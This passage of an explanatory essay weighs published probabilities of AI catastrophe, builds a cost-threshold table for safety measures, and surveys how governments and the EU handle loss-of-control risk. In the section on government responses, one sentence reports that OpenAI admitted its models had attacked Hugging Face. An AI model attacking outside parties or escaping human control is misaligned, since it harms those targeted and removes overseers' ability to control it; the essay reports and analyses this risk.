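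The most practical reply is that subjective probabilities have proved useful elsewhere. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, whose clients pay for estimates on questions such as whether Congress will impeach a president. If the team says 17%, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better over the years than one who picks a number at random. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, since others can check forecasters' records on impeachments and elections. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to state such an opinion. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity before 2100 at 20%.

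Scott Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who knew nothing about the question should answer 50%, a claim that the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks. If the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, such a person might give each 50%. If survival is then split into survival under AI control and survival in freedom, the same person would give extinction 33%, despite knowing no more than before. But this barely affects Alexander's argument, because he goes on to say that nobody is that ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world.

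Alexander compares quoting Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate with reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Listeners learn from either statement that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, and where to look for them, though neither statement is itself an argument. The comparison makes the AI estimates look better supported than they are. Climatologists largely agree with each other and have tested their models against decades of measurements, whereas LeCun, who is also a pioneer of AI, reached the opposite conclusion from Bengio.

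*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities for events such as AI catastrophe can be useful to policymakers alongside other tools, such as scenario planning. Whether they are useful depends a good deal on the policy under discussion.

### When the number would change a decision

In a comment on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a researcher who works on models of AI risk shares Baum's view that an estimate matters only when it could change a decision, and recommends setting decision thresholds first. The simplest version needs three quantities. Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *r* the share of that risk the measure would remove, and *c* its cost as a share of what a catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worthwhile if

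*P* × *r* > *c*, or in other words if *P* > *c* / *r*.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth. If it costs 0.05% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.05% / 10% = 0.5%. If it costs 1%, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%. The table applies both thresholds to some of the estimates quoted earlier, assuming the measure works for the whole period each estimate covers.

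| Estimated risk | Value of cutting it by a tenth | Worth a cost of 0.05%? | Worth a cost of 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, extinction by 2100) | 0.038% | No, but close | No |
| 3% (median AI expert, extinction by 2100) | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum, within a decade) | 1% | Yes | Breaks even |
| 20% (Bengio, catastrophic outcome) | 2% | Yes | Yes |

The cheaper measure is worthwhile whether the risk is 3% or 20%, so a rough estimate is enough to justify it. Even someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is three times too high should support it. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the estimates are too unreliable to be useful. For the expensive measure, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and so does the range of 3% to 30% that Ord's own margin of error allows. Here Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because a government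 could justify either decision by choosing which expert to cite. Maxwell also left out the words "more than", and without them the expensive measure only breaks even.

If we value what would be lost at a century of the world's economic output, a cost of 0.05% of that value is about 18 days of output, and a cost of 1% is a full year. Few policies under discussion cost nearly that much. A measure that costs one day's output, roughly $300 billion, and cuts the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.03%, which is well below even the superforecasters' median.

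The other two inputs are at least as uncertain as the probability. If the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the thresholds rise from 0.5% to 5% and from 10% to 100%. If it increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no estimate of *P* can justify it. They could therefore accept Hubinger's 10% and still oppose the restrictions. Similarly, a government may reject a measure because it doubts the measure would work, not because it thinks the risk is low.

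A reader commented under their essay that AI risk has no obvious baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI companies, however, make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making products that people want to buy. An expert who estimates the risk at 10% is already assuming some of this work, and usually nobody knows how much, so it is hard to say what a new safety law would add.

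The value of what would be lost is a moral question as well as an economic one. Some people count everyone who might ever live. If that makes the loss a thousand times larger, the measure that cost 1% of the loss costs only 0.001% of it, and the risk needed to justify the measure falls from 10% to 0.01%. That difference is far larger than the eightfold gap between the estimates of the median AI expert and the median superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. Cremer and Kemp object that giving possible future people the same weight as living ones is probably a minority view, and that researchers who build it into their work are deciding for everyone else. They also point out that a billion peaceful years without major technological progress would be an existential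 catastrophe under Bostrom's original definition. A minister who reads that experts put "existential catastrophe" at 10% is unlikely to know that the term can include such a future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, also advises against using P(doom). L'Express credits him with popularising the term, but *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes him as saying that his best-known post on humanity's chances was about improving the odds, and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". Policymakers can often do without one. If two measures cost the same, a government should prefer the one that removes more of the risk, however large the risk is. It needs an absolute number only to decide whether either measure is worth the money.

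### What the numbers may crowd out

Harford doubts whether swapping P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI, though he includes extinction, along with jobs and misinformation, among the subjects that need one. Some forecasts help people make decisions, he argues, but others serve as small talk, get attention or build the forecaster's reputation.

A forecast can be accurate and still leave out what decision-makers need to know. Harford repeats an example from the strategist Kees van der Heijden, who met planners at a large manufacturer of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even if their figure had been exactly right, they could not have learned from it that customers were about to buy laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a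 government that knew the true risk from AI was 10% would still not know whether the danger came from stolen models, from systems that build their own successors or from something else, and these call for different laws.

Shendruk makes the stronger claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a driverless car that hit a child and a scam that used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

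This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It doesn't answer Harford, because the experiments used headlines and didn't compare percentages with other ways of describing the danger. They also measured what people worry about, not how a parliament or a news programme divides its limited time. When a BBC interviewer asks Hinton whether 10% is reasonable, there is time for one fewer question about what he thinks governments should do.

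### What governments have done with the numbers

Politicians responded to the September statements, but few mentioned the percentage. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote an open letter to the prime minister calling for an international treaty on the safe development of AI. When CBS News asked the UK's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims, a government spokesperson described the institute's tests of new models but did not discuss how likely extinction is. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let Congress shut down AI models that threaten the public. Its sponsors introduced it in July, two months before Hubinger's post. OpenAI had by then admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and that incident seems to have helped the bill more than any estimate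 did.

Official documents mostly avoid giving a probability of AI extinction. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about thirty countries support, is the field's closest equivalent to the climate panel's reviews. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that experts disagreed greatly about loss of control over AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance of happening but deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The summary gave no percentages for these views, although Bengio had publicly given his own estimate of 20% two years earlier. According to Scribner, the 2026 edition found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Other people can test that claim, and Hubinger, who calls the risk from current models low, would probably accept it, but it does not establish how large the risk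 will be in 2036.

Britain's National Risk Register shows that governments are willing to publish probabilities when they think they can support them. The 2023 edition placed most sudden disasters in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, usually for the chance of a reasonable worst case within five years. It put a pandemic in the 5–25% band. It listed AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk and gave it no band. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is equivalent to about 5.1% over five years if the risk is constant, which falls in the same band as a pandemic.

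Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must make the first estimate of the probability and severity of several large-scale risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control. They may give a probability distribution or use a word such as "moderate". Unlike people who post estimates on X, they must also send regulators the analysis behind their estimates.
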